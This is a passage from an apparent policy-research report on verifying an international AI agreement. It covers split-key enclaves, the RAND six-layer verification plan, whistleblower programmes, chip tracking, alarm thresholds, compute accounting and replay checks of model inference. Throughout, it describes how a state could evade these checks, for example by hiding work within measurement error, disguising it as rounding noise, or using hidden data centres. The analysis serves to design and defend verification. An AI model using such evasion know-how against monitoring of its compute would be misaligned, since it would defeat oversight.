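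Connell and colleagues measured an average of 365 milliseconds to store a key, and say that recovering one takes almost as long. About 70% of that time is spent waiting for the servers, and most of the rest is spent checking attestation. Their test system, with capacity for 10 million users, cost $2,110 a month to run, or about $0.0025 per user per year.

Signal seems to have withdrawn SVR3 after a short time. In early 2024, it added support for production SVR3 enclaves to its software library. In July 2024, Connell and colleagues wrote that an initial version had reached millions of users and that Signal was still deploying the full system. SVR2, the service then in production, used only one kind of enclave. On 31 January 2025, Signal removed a deprecated field for SVR3 login credentials from its server code, and in July 2025 it added code for a service called SecureValueRecoveryB. These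 changes don't prove that Signal withdrew SVR3 or show why it would have. The design and measurements are still useful, but SVR3 doesn't show that a service split among three makers can run for years.

### Two of three or three of three

Signal's three-maker design and Myst's prototype both require every share. A 2-of-3 scheme would keep working if one maker's hardware broke down, but an attacker would have to compromise only two makers' hardware. Suppose each maker's hardware has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 2% chance of being out of service when needed, and that all these events are independent.

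| Scheme | Chance that the attacker gets the secret | Chance that the owner cannot use it |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 5% | 2% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 5.9% |

The 2-of-3 scheme is better than a single chip at keeping the secret and is out of service less often. The 3-of-3 scheme is nearly 60 times better than 2-of-3 at keeping the secret, but it is out of service three times as often as a single chip.

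A lower threshold would also weaken Signal's limit on guesses. If each of the three enclaves allows ten uses, there are 30 uses in total. Each guess would take two, so an attacker would get 15 guesses. An attacker who had already compromised one enclave could use it without limit and would need only one use of either of the other two per guess, which allows 20 guesses.

Signal had good reason to favour secrecy, because most users still have a copy of the secret on their phones and could make a new backup if one enclave type failed. Only people who lost their phones before doing so would lose data. Mavroudis and colleagues argue that a malicious chip that stops working is easier to detect and replace than one that quietly leaks a key.

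An outage could be more serious for the two states, because either could refuse to sign off-switch licences that need both signatures. If a neutral party held the third share in a 2-of-3 scheme, neither state could block or issue licences alone. But the neutral party could side with one state against the other, so both would have to trust it not to.

### What the makers have in common

The figures in the table apply only if the makers' hardware fails independently. If there is also a 1% chance that a common cause compromises all three, the attacker's chance of defeating the 3-of-3 scheme rises from about 0.01% to 1%, and of defeating 2-of-3 from 0.7% to 1.7%. The attacker is then less than twice as likely to defeat 2-of-3 as 3-of-3, while 3-of-3 is still out of service far more often.

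| Possible common cause | Myst | Signal's SVR3 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | One trusted operator chooses and sets up the chips | Signal runs all three services |
| Software | Cards run versions of one program | Enclaves run the same core code, and every phone runs Signal's app |
| Access | A compromised host can ask the chips to sign or decrypt | One server handles all logins |
| Cloud or building | All the cards sit on one board | Three separate cloud companies |
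| Hardware | Different makers, but the same smartcard standard | Different kinds of enclave, but similar processors and memory |

Software is probably the greatest weakness of both systems. In SVR3, a fault in the shared enclave code could expose all three enclaves, however different their hardware is. A malicious version of the app would be worse, because it could copy the PIN as the user typed it. Connell and colleagues accept that users have to trust the app. Signal publishes the app and enclave code so that outsiders can look for faults, and the phone connects only to enclave code it recognises. These measures make secret changes harder, but everyone could still overlook the same mistake, as programmers did in the Knight–Leveson experiment.

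The hardware is also less diverse than the list of makers suggests. In the tests, the Amazon enclaves ran on m5 machines, which Amazon builds with Intel processors. Nitro's isolation comes from Amazon's own technology rather than from SGX, but a serious flaw in Intel's processors might still affect two of the three enclaves. Servers from all three clouds also use standard memory modules. Connell and colleagues discuss a device that an attacker plugs in between the memory and the rest of the computer to tamper with the data. A technique like this developed against one maker's processors might work on another's with modest changes. The attacker would need physical access to the servers, which is a real obstacle for a criminal who has to get into three companies' data centres, but not for a prover that keeps all the machines in its own building.

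Connell and colleagues base their security claim on time as well as diversity. They think an attacker is unlikely to find flaws in all three kinds of enclave before Signal can notice one and replace the affected machines. Some repairs only require moving the service to patched servers. But if the enclave code has to change, phones need a new version of the app, which takes about 90 days to reach all users. An attacker who saves up flaws until they have one for each kind of enclave would give Signal no warning.

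Whether the chips are independent also depends on who the attacker is. Mavroudis and colleagues name NXP, STMicroelectronics, Samsung, Infineon and Athena as smartcard makers with their own factories. An ordinary criminal would find it very hard to infiltrate three of them, but China might suspect that the United States could influence all five, since none is Chinese. Each state could supply one chip for every group, as in Aarne and Petrie's proposal for two security processors, and would then be sure that at least its own chip was honest.

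Connell and colleagues considered dividing trust among separate organisations but concluded that reliable ones are hard and expensive to find, so they used different enclaves under one operator. Rival states already have separate organisations that would never knowingly help each other cheat, so they could divide the operation and the software between them as well as the hardware, which neither Myst nor SVR3 does.

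### Protecting a secret and checking a report

One honest chip can protect a divided key by keeping its share secret, even if it doesn't know what the other chips are doing or whether they are honest. But when chips use a divided key to sign a report that a data centre ran only approved models, a chip can't use its share to check whether the report is true.

Suppose a Myst group of three chips signs such reports. The prover would have to compromise all three chips to forge a signature, but if it controls an authorised host, it can get them to sign a false report without compromising any. The chips check that a request comes from an authorised host, not that the statement is correct. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that malware on an authorised host could use Myst to sign documents, although it could not extract the key.

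The signature is evidence of what happened only if each signer checks the report for itself, for example by rerunning part of the recorded computation, and refuses to sign if the result is different. One honest signer can then block a false report. A verifier could also collect separate reports from several computers and investigate any disagreement.

Signal's limit on guesses avoids this problem because each enclave only has to count how often it has used its own key. Any one of them can enforce the limit by not taking part. Petrie's off-switch works in a similar way, since each security block counts only its own operations.

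Checking a workload by rerunning it on several computers exposes its data, including the model weights, to all of them, whereas chips that hold shares of a key never hold the whole key. Mavroudis and colleagues make this criticism of earlier designs that ran copies of a computation on several kinds of processor, which could catch a wrong result but did not keep the data confidential. If three computers each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised, a false report has about a 0.01% chance of getting past all three, but there is about a 14% chance that the data reaches at least one compromised computer.

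In principle, computers can run any calculation on shares of data without seeing the data itself, as in the protocols that Aumann and Lindell studied, but this would be far too slow for a large AI model. The computers that check a workload therefore have to handle the real data, and the prover needs another way to stop a compromised computer from sending it out.

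## Six verification layers for an international AI agreement

Baker and colleagues propose that the two states check sensitive records in a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both of them guard. The verifier supplies and operates the machines, so it has reason to believe their results. The prover controls everything that leaves the building, blocks radio signals, and stops staff from taking storage devices out. These controls would make it difficult to get the model weights out, even with a sabotaged computer.

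The cluster is part of a larger plan that RAND, an American research institute, released in July 2025 as a working paper, before formal peer review. The plan covers AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, including rules about their models, data and code. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and arranged the most promising mechanisms into six layers.

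### Four ways to hide a violation

A prover that wants to run a forbidden model could hide it in four ways, and the plan sets the verifier a goal for each:

1. The prover runs the forbidden model but declares an approved one. The verifier has to confirm that declared work took place as claimed.
2. The prover declares the model truthfully and hopes nobody notices that it breaks the rules. The verifier has to test the declared models, data and code against the rules.
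3. The prover runs the model in a known data centre and leaves it out of its declarations. The verifier has to account for nearly all the computing in known data centres.
4. The prover uses a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. The verifier has to confirm that no large hidden ones exist.

Baker and colleagues adapted this scheme from the IAEA, which checks whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete. The prover needs only one of the four routes to violate the agreement, and will presumably choose the one least likely to be detected. Suppose the verifier would detect 90% of violations on each of the first three routes but only 40% on the fourth. A prover that chose the fourth route would then have a 40% chance of being caught, and better sensors in the known data centres would not raise it.

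A prover could also do some undeclared work at known sites and some on hidden chips, keeping each part too small to count as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each check to prevent this.

### The six layers

Each layer has to cover all four routes, so that it could verify compliance on its own. The table summarises how Baker and colleagues assess the layers.

| Layer | Source of evidence | What the verifier must trust | What is missing | Readiness |
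|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Code and data on the chip itself | The chip's designer, factory and firmware | A way to identify models and data in disguised code; proof that a chip matches its published design | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably get around them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The taps and the trusted cluster | Suitable taps; a method of showing that the traffic came only from declared work | Needs research; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware beside the chip |
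| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar measurements | The sensors and the trusted cluster | Tests for faked records; better estimates of what a workload should consume | Needs research, but can be fitted to existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report a violation | The honesty of those who come forward | Evidence that they work against a small, loyal team | Could start soon |
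| Interviews | Contradictions and slips in what staff tell the verifier | The interviewers' judgement | A reliable way to recognise lies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked systems | The agencies that collect it | Evidence that other states can check | Already exists; effectiveness unclear |

The chip layer could give the most direct evidence. A chip could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a model, but the prover might delete the certificate for a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that each chip keep a permanent count of the certificates it has issued. They doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. If the verifier found an irreparable flaw in four million H100s, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

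Taps and sensors avoid this problem because states can add them to chips they already have, and can choose simpler parts from suppliers they trust. But precise results might require one device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Both layers also infer what a chip is doing from outside, so a small undeclared workload could fall within the margin of error and go undetected.

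Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but these answers are untested. Until much more research is done, they expect that a prover could get around all three technical layers. They want pilot projects, then attacks by leading security experts, before anyone mass-produces the devices.

### What insiders can reveal

The other three layers rely on the difficulty of keeping a large project secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's on Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. A secret project would also involve the officials who ordered it and anyone who helped defeat the technical layers.

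Suppose each person who knows of a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 94% if 287 people know, but only 18% if 20 do. A prover would therefore keep the team small, choose loyal members and watch them closely. Surveillance would also make their decisions less independent, because one threat can silence everyone. AI systems that take over engineering work could shrink the team further.

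Sending anonymous messages over the internet offers staff little protection, because their employer may be watching them through cameras and spyware. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the verifier has secured. All visits would be the same length, so the prover could not tell who had reported something.

During the visit, the employee would read the prover's declarations about their own work on a computer that both sides guard, with the screen turned away from both. The verifier would take only a hash of the declarations, to check that they match those the prover made elsewhere. This lets employees expose a violation they didn't already know about. For example, an engineer who knows that a project used 5,000 chips might read that it used 10,000, which would suggest that the other 5,000 were doing something else.

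A programme could also offer whistleblowers rewards or asylum, and could discourage false accusations by paying only after independent confirmation. The US securities regulator awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023, but they were reporting companies to their own government. This makes it a weak precedent for a treaty, where whistleblowers would be reporting their government to a rival and might regard that as treason.

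Interviews could reveal violations that people would never deliberately report. Interviewers might ask several engineers about the same project and compare their answers, but a small group can rehearse its story. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the prover's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from them. Smaller states could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a strong reason to expose the other. However, an agency may refuse to show its evidence for fear of revealing its sources, and an accusation from a rival proves little by itself. Better security against the theft of model weights would also make it harder for agencies to check a data centre by hacking it.

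Researchers disagree about how far a verifier can rely on these layers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, while Harack and colleagues consider personnel-based checks quick to set up but less suitable as an independent foundation for an agreement. The last view seems the safest, because the prover decides how many people know about a violation and the verifier can't find out that number.

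### Hidden data centres

The fourth route may be the hardest to close, since taps and sensors can't help at a site where nobody has installed them. Satellites can detect the construction of a data centre or a power station, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that they can tell AI data centres from the tens of thousands of others. A prover could also put its chips underground or underwater. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement for this reason, though they note that evasion is risky because few companies know how to build an underwater data centre and their employees could reveal it.

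Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips instead. Fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and track it from there. They would visit declared data centres, check the identity numbers of a random sample of chips, and keep cameras and guarded exits in place to detect any removal of chips. As with the altered chips in Petrie's fleet, checking a few hundred at random would probably reveal a large diversion.

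But a sample drawn from the register can't reveal a chip that was never on it. To find such chips, inspectors have to compare the register with factory production records, which may be incomplete for older chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions of AI chips already in use. States would have to compile one from declarations, company sales records and intelligence. A prover that already had a secret stock of chips when the agreement began would be in the best position to cheat.

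The search for buildings becomes even less useful if developers can train a model across many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that developers would lose little efficiency this way, so an agreement would have to cover small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart think a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered. Chip tracking doesn't depend on site size. It would fail if a prover could use thousands of ordinary consumer devices, but such a network would probably involve many people, making it easier for the personnel layers to detect.

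Chips that need a licence, like those in Petrie's design, would provide a second defence against hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues consider this only partly independent of tracking, since inspectors would still have to find the factories and any older chips without locks.

### How far the layers are independent

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" because each one, if fully built, would cover all four routes with its own mechanisms. But the layers share some equipment, people and assumptions. The paper's appendices describe many of these dependencies separately, and the table collects the main ones.

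| What goes wrong | Layers that it weakens or defeats | Layers that still work |
|---|---|---|
| The prover compromises the trusted cluster | Taps and sensors, whose records it analyses | Chip features that run the tests themselves; whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |
| Inspectors lose access to the data centres | Chip features, taps and sensors, since nobody can check for tampering | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |
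| The prover's declarations leave out a site | Taps, sensors and chip certificates at that site | Chip tracking and licence locks, if in place; whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |
| The chip's supplier helps the prover | Chip features, and reruns on the same type of chip | Records from taps and sensors; whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |
| Disguised code or data fools the verifier's tests | Chip features and sensors; taps in part | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |
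| The prover keeps its staff away from the verifier | Whistleblower visits and interviews | Chip features, taps, sensors and intelligence |
| A small, loyal team carries out the violation | Whistleblowers, interviews and informants | Chip features, taps and sensors; intercepted messages and hacking |
| The agreed tests fail to measure what makes a model dangerous | All six | None |

If the prover shuts out inspectors or stops its employees from visiting, the verifier notices at once and can treat the refusal as a violation. A compromised cluster, a dishonest supplier or a successful disguise is far more dangerous, because it gives no warning and affects more than one technical mechanism.

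The first five rows mainly concern the three technical layers, and the next two mainly concern the personnel layers. A cautious verifier might therefore count two independent groups rather than six independent layers. Suppose each layer detects half of all violations. If all six layers fail independently, together they miss 1.6% of violations (0.5⁶). If the layers within each group always miss the same violations, but the two groups fail independently, they miss 25% (0.5²). The true figure could lie anywhere between these, and would be higher if one cause could defeat both groups.

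Two schemes from Harack and colleagues have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. One relies on confidential computing in the AI chips, the other on special network hardware. Both need cryptographic commitments, continuous inspection of the hardware, very strong security and a neutral data centre in which to examine the evidence, although Harack and colleagues describe them as independent mechanisms "backed by different roots of trust". A prover that secretly controlled the neutral data centre could defeat both schemes without breaking the chips or the network hardware.

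The layers can also strengthen one another. Baker and colleagues interviewed an expert in chip manufacturing who said that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip design, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A prover that sabotages chips therefore creates new potential whistleblowers. If its secret team has to grow from 20 people to 60, the chance of a report in the earlier example rises from 18% to 45%. An attack on the chips then makes the whistleblower layer more likely to work, which is better than if the two layers were independent. The benefit is smaller if two or three people can find and exploit a software flaw without help.

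Verification can't solve the problem in the last row of the table. All six layers may show that a model passed the agreed test, but they can't show that the test was good. Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rules to separate research.

### One alarm or two

Every added layer brings its own false alarms, so the verifier needs a rule for when to act. Suppose there are six independent layers, each of which detects a violation half the time and raises a false alarm in 1% of inspections where there is no violation. These figures are only illustrative, since Baker and colleagues assess the layers qualitatively.

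If the verifier acts on any alarm, it misses a violation only when all six layers do:

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

When the prover is honest, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

If the verifier waits for two alarms, it also misses the violations that only one layer detects. There are six ways for this to happen, so the chance of a miss is 7 × 0.5⁶, or 10.9%. The chance of two or more false alarms is

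1 − 0.99⁶ − 6 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.15%

| Alarms needed before acting | Violations missed | False alarms when the prover is honest |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| Two | 10.9% | 0.15% |
| Three | 34.4% | 0.002% |

Requiring two alarms instead of one before making an accusation makes a missed violation seven times as likely and a false accusation one-fortieth as likely. If an honest prover were inspected 80 times a year, the one-alarm rule would produce nearly five false accusations annually. The two-alarm rule would produce one every eight or nine years, which an agreement is much more likely to survive.

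The share of findings that are real violations also depends on how common violations are. If the prover cheats in one inspection out of a hundred, only about one in seven findings is a real violation under the one-alarm rule, compared with about six in seven under the two-alarm rule.

These results again assume independence. A harmless software update might change both the traffic between the chips and the power they use, and set off the taps and the sensors together. If this happened in 0.5% of inspections, false alarms under the two-alarm rule would rise from 0.15% to about 0.65%. The verifier could require one alarm from a technical layer and one from a personnel layer, which are less likely to share an innocent cause. With the original figures, this would cut false alarms to 0.09%, but the verifier would miss 23% of violations because a single group of three layers often misses a violation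 entirely.

### Acting on an ambiguous finding

The verifier doesn't have to choose one threshold for everything. Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity, which supply much of the content that Cankaya's escalation procedure lacks:

- The verifier asks for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, as in some arms control agreements.
- It investigates the suspicious site or project more closely, with more random checks and more interviews.
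- It asks for more intrusive access. The compliance tests might release more than a yes or no, or more people might examine the records, starting with the prover's own employees. As a last resort, the verifier might read the code itself.
- It demands that some or all of the prover's data centres shut down during the investigation.
- It imposes part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability.

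A single alarm could justify the first two responses, while the others might require a second alarm or an unsatisfactory explanation. Suppose a closer investigation confirms 95% of real violations and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. If the verifier investigates after any alarm and accuses the prover only after confirmation, it misses 6.5% of violations and falsely accuses an honest prover in about 0.06% of inspections. Both rates are lower than under the two-alarm rule, but the verifier has to investigate an honest prover in almost 6% of inspections.

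The result depends on whether the investigation can find anything new. In a data centre with complete records, the verifier can examine more of them. If the recording device itself failed, the investigation may not resolve the doubt.

Investigations are also expensive and disruptive for the prover, which gives honest provers a reason to keep careful records. The partial penalties are meant to deter a prover from committing many small violations, each with a plausible excuse, that together could gain it as much as a large one. Penalising every unexplained anomaly makes that strategy less attractive. Honest provers would sometimes be penalised too, so the penalties would have to be mild compared with the consequences of leaving the agreement.

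### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

The technical layers need years of work, and states might want an agreement sooner. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected chips that can reliably prove their location to be at least two years away. NVIDIA has since begun to check where some of its chips are, but a treaty needs checks that a state can't defeat even when the chips are in its own building.

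Scher and Thiergart make a similar case for limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model across many groups of chips requires the groups to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a group that only answers text questions sends out very little. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. They could use cameras and visits to check whether anyone had changed the wiring, without having to see the code. Scher and Thiergart think this could work with minor changes to existing equipment.

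The pods would be only a partial solution for the two states' rule. They would make it hard to train a large forbidden model but wouldn't stop the prover from running one it already had. They would also block some legitimate uses, such as generating video, and might fail if developers found ways to train with less communication.

States may refuse access where it matters most. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that an agreement may have to cover this. They advise states to build AI data centres away from other sensitive sites, so that inspectors see as little else as possible. They also put more hope in devices outside the AI chip, which engineers might design, build and install in as little as several months of concentrated work.

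Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about a more demanding device, a secure processor sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip. They allow one to two years for development and another year for production and installation. Part of the difference is that a narrow-purpose network device is easier to build than an enclosure that must destroy the chip if someone opens it. Neither estimate includes the time rival governments would need to agree on a design, which could be considerable, judging by the UK–Norway evidence.

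All three reports conclude that states could eventually verify many rules about large-scale AI, given serious political effort. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were independent. Miles Brundage is an author of both the RAND paper and the report by Harack and colleagues, and Aaron Scher also contributed to the Harack report. All three reports also focus on data centres. Harack and colleagues expect that states will have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of serious effort.

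Together, the reports suggest that states could start an early agreement with chip registers, inspectors, whistleblower programmes and intelligence, add taps and sensors as they become reliable, and leave secure AI chips until last. This early version would depend heavily on people and access, so it might deter a large violation but would struggle to detect a small, well-hidden one.

### Limits on the verifier's power

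A system that can detect forbidden AI work can also give its operators access to secrets and control over other people's computers. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. One of their main safeguards is to monitor only very large projects. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 H100s, so a rule that covered a few dozen AI chips would require governments to watch ordinary consumers. With this limit, a dangerous model running on a few chips may escape notice.

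They would also restrict what the verifier can learn. Both sides would agree in advance on which questions interviewers may ask, and employees could tell the prover if the verifier pressed them for trade secrets. Reruns require stored records, which may include private conversations with AI systems. The prover could keep these for only a few days when nothing looks wrong, and large customers could store their own. Even a list of data centres is sensitive, since it could help an enemy choose targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

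Licence locks raise the most serious concern because they could shut down a country's AI chips. Baker and colleagues, like Petrie, suggest requiring the approval of several parties. Another option is to let the prover issue its own licences from a small number of known chips, while the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier would then know about every licence but could not refuse one. The prover would want backup licensing chips in secure places, in case a rival sabotaged the first set.

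A neutral organisation might be a safer verifier than a rival state because it has less reason to steal secrets, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a great power's intelligence services. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

Safeguards against abuse can conflict with what makes verification easier. Scher and Thiergart would like AI chips to be in fewer countries and buildings, so that there are fewer governments to persuade and fewer sites to inspect. They point out that many people could still own the chips or rent them remotely. But the government that controls a building could cut off all the owners and renters who use the chips there, and countries without such buildings would have to rely on that government's goodwill.

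## Checking declared work against power, memory and recomputation

In the two-state example, the prover declares which models its chips ran and for how long. If it also ran a forbidden model, it must omit that work from the declaration or disguise it as something else. But the work used electricity, the model's weights took up memory, and the declared results have to match what the declared computation produces. The more of these a verifier checks separately, the harder it is to write a false declaration that agrees with all of them.

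### Subtracting the declared work

Compute accounting estimates the total work a cluster did and subtracts the work the prover declared. Baker and colleagues would estimate the total with analog sensors such as power meters, and rerun samples of the declared work to check that it is real. Anything left over is undeclared work or measurement error.

Imagine a cluster of 10,000 chips. Each draws 200 watts when idle and 700 when fully busy, and its power rises in proportion to its work. Over a month the meters show an average of 500 watts per chip, so the chips did

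(500 − 200) / (700 − 200) = 60%

of the work they could have done, which is their utilisation. The prover's declarations account for 56%. The missing 4 percentage points equal 400 chips working at full speed all month.

An honest prover could show the same gap because of measurement and conversion errors. A 1% error in the meters is 5 watts per chip, or 1 percentage point of utilisation. A 5% error in the verifier's conversion from watts to work adds 3 points. The table shows how many chips a prover could hide within the combined error if the meters are always wrong by 1%.

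| Error in converting watts to work | Combined error | Chips hidden among 10,000 | Chips hidden among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 points | 700 | 7,000 |
| 5% | 4 points | 400 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 1.6 points | 160 | 1,600 |

Over a year, 400 chips provide 3.5 million chip-hours, which exceeds the total from 1,000 chips running for three months. A three-month run on 1,000 chips is about the smallest project the RAND plan is meant to cover, so accounting at this accuracy could miss a serious violation.

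Buying more meters would not help much, because a mistake in the conversion applies to every chip and does not average out. Independent meter errors do, so if 10,000 meters each have an independent error of 5%, their average is wrong by only about 0.05%. The prover may also know its chips better than the verifier does, and could then work out which way the verifier's estimate is wrong and use the whole margin.

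The conversion from power to work is still poorly understood. DORSAL (2026), a computing laboratory at Polytechnique Montréal, lists among its open questions whether a GPU's power draw is proportional to its work or has a high fixed floor. It also asks how accurate NVIDIA's built-in power readings are when work comes in short bursts that fall between samples. *Flop around and find out*, an online account of an experiment, estimates the size of training runs from power and utilisation, but only on a workstation with two GPUs.

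The verifier could improve the conversion by attaching its own meter to a chip of the same type and rerunning some of the declared work on it. This would also help against a prover that declares its work truthfully but exaggerates how much computing the work needed.

### Why two honest runs can differ

Replay means running a declared computation again to see whether it gives the recorded output. Even an honest prover's output may not match exactly, because computers round their numbers, so the order of the additions can change the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, since 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

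AI chips add many products in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip's circuits, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same input on a large Qwen model gave 80 different outputs, although the software always picked the highest-scoring token (a word or part of a word).

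Rounding differences are a problem for the verifier because a prover could blame any mismatch on them. It could also make small changes to its software or outputs that look like rounding.

### Reproducing every bit

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that most of this variation is predictable. A result that changes with the batch size is still reproducible if the verifier knows the batch size. Random variation arises when several parts of a chip add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this only in certain routines for models compressed to integers. With Qwen3 8B, for example, repeated runs differed under one routine and matched under another.

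For exact replay, the prover has to log five things:

1. The chip model
2. The exact weights, in the compressed form it used
3. How it divided the model among chips
4. The version of every piece of software, including any custom routines
5. The batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and the prover can record it as one whole number per step. If the software mixes requests at different stages, the prover also has to record each request's stage and length.

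Cankaya tested models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, mostly with inputs of about 10,000 tokens. When he fixed these conditions, repeated runs gave results that matched bit for bit, except in the integer cases. Results also matched between different A100 GPUs rented from two cloud companies, so a verifier could rerun the work on its own A100.

He then wrote a program that imitates the rounding of NVIDIA's GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one type of block in Qwen3 4B, a small language model, it matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 exactly. For the more complicated type, none of 71 million intermediate values differed. He also checked a complete pass through the model's 36 layers on the A100. The remaining gap he reports is on the H100 with short inputs, where NVIDIA's library sometimes uses a proprietary routine. At 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values in one step differed.

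The program also makes the verifier less dependent on the chip's supplier, because the program can run on an ordinary processor from another maker. Cankaya had to measure real NVIDIA chips to write the program, but anyone with such a chip can repeat the measurements.

Exact replay can also reveal work that the prover did not declare. If the prover processed undeclared requests in the same batch as declared ones, the larger batch may have changed the rounding of the declared results. A rough comparison would miss this change. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100 without imitating the A100's rounding, a false batch size made hardly more difference than the change of chip, while a different compression format made a difference 27 times as large.

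However, the rounding does not always depend on the batch size. In Cankaya's tests, the effect disappeared when models processed inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, and some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results when models generated text. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 wrote software whose results never depend on the batch size. Such software makes replay simpler, but its outputs contain no trace of extra requests. Cankaya suggests an agreement could require software whose rounding depends on the batch size.

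*Signed but Steerable* (2026) supports part of this with independent measurements of embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Repeated runs gave identical results, but the results changed with batch size and processor type, usually by about one part in ten million. In one integer format, they changed by up to 0.03 depending on which other inputs were in the batch. Cankaya, by contrast, never saw the content of neighbouring requests affect the results. A verifier that allows such formats would need a record of the whole batch, not just its size.

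### Tolerating small differences

DiFR checks a language model's output when exact replay is impractical, for instance because a provider uses several kinds of chip. The model gives each possible next token a score. The software then adds random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier that knows the seed can add the same random numbers to its own scores and measure how far the total for the prover's token falls below the highest total. When the prover is honest, over 98% of tokens match exactly. The verifier averages the shortfall over many tokens, and a large average indicates a cause other than rounding.

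Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on A100 and H200 GPUs, with about a million output tokens per set-up. Some set-ups were honest but used different hardware, and others contained a deliberate fault. They measured detection by AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and looked only at thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. The method detected weights compressed to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

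A second version compares the model's internal values, which the prover condenses into short fingerprints as the model runs. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens.

| | Exact replay | DiFR with tokens | DiFR with fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the prover records | The five details above | The seed and the sampling method | 0.4 to 30 bytes per token for very reliable detection of the subtler change |
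| Result | Match or mismatch | A score over hundreds or thousands of tokens | A score over a few tokens |
| Main weakness | One missing detail can cause a mismatch | Small deviations can pass as noise | Doesn't show that the model wrote the text |

The last weakness is that a prover can run an approved model over text from any source and get valid fingerprints. The token version closes this gap, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions for critical applications.

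Mismatched hardware makes DiFR less sensitive. The 30-byte figure in the table is for Qwen3-30B-A3B run on an A100 and checked on an H200. When the verifier accepted results from several kinds of hardware for this model, the standard score could no longer reliably detect a small change to the sampling randomness, although some other ways of combining the scores could. One standard software package differed so much from another that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest results. Under a treaty, the choice of which differences count as honest would partly determine how much a prover could hide.

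### The cost of checking a sample

Replay is practical because the verifier needs to check only a random sample, as with the altered chips in Petrie's fleet. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and requests of 6,000 tokens, Cankaya estimates that three modern server processors could do the raw arithmetic for 3,200 checks a day. Imitating the rounding takes at least ten times as much computation, so the verifier would need at least 30 processors. In his most demanding case, with ten times as many checks and requests of 100,000 tokens, it would need at least 2,750. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the prover demonstrate a result without showing its data, remain much slower. In one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite, proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter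 model took 803 seconds.

Sampling is less likely to catch a small violation, and much less likely if the violation is brief. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many AI models, handled about 2 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, or some 330 million requests of this size. If a prover handling that many requests misreported 1,000 of them a day, 3,200 daily checks would have only a 1% chance of finding one on any given day. Over a year of daily misreporting, the chance would rise to about 97%.

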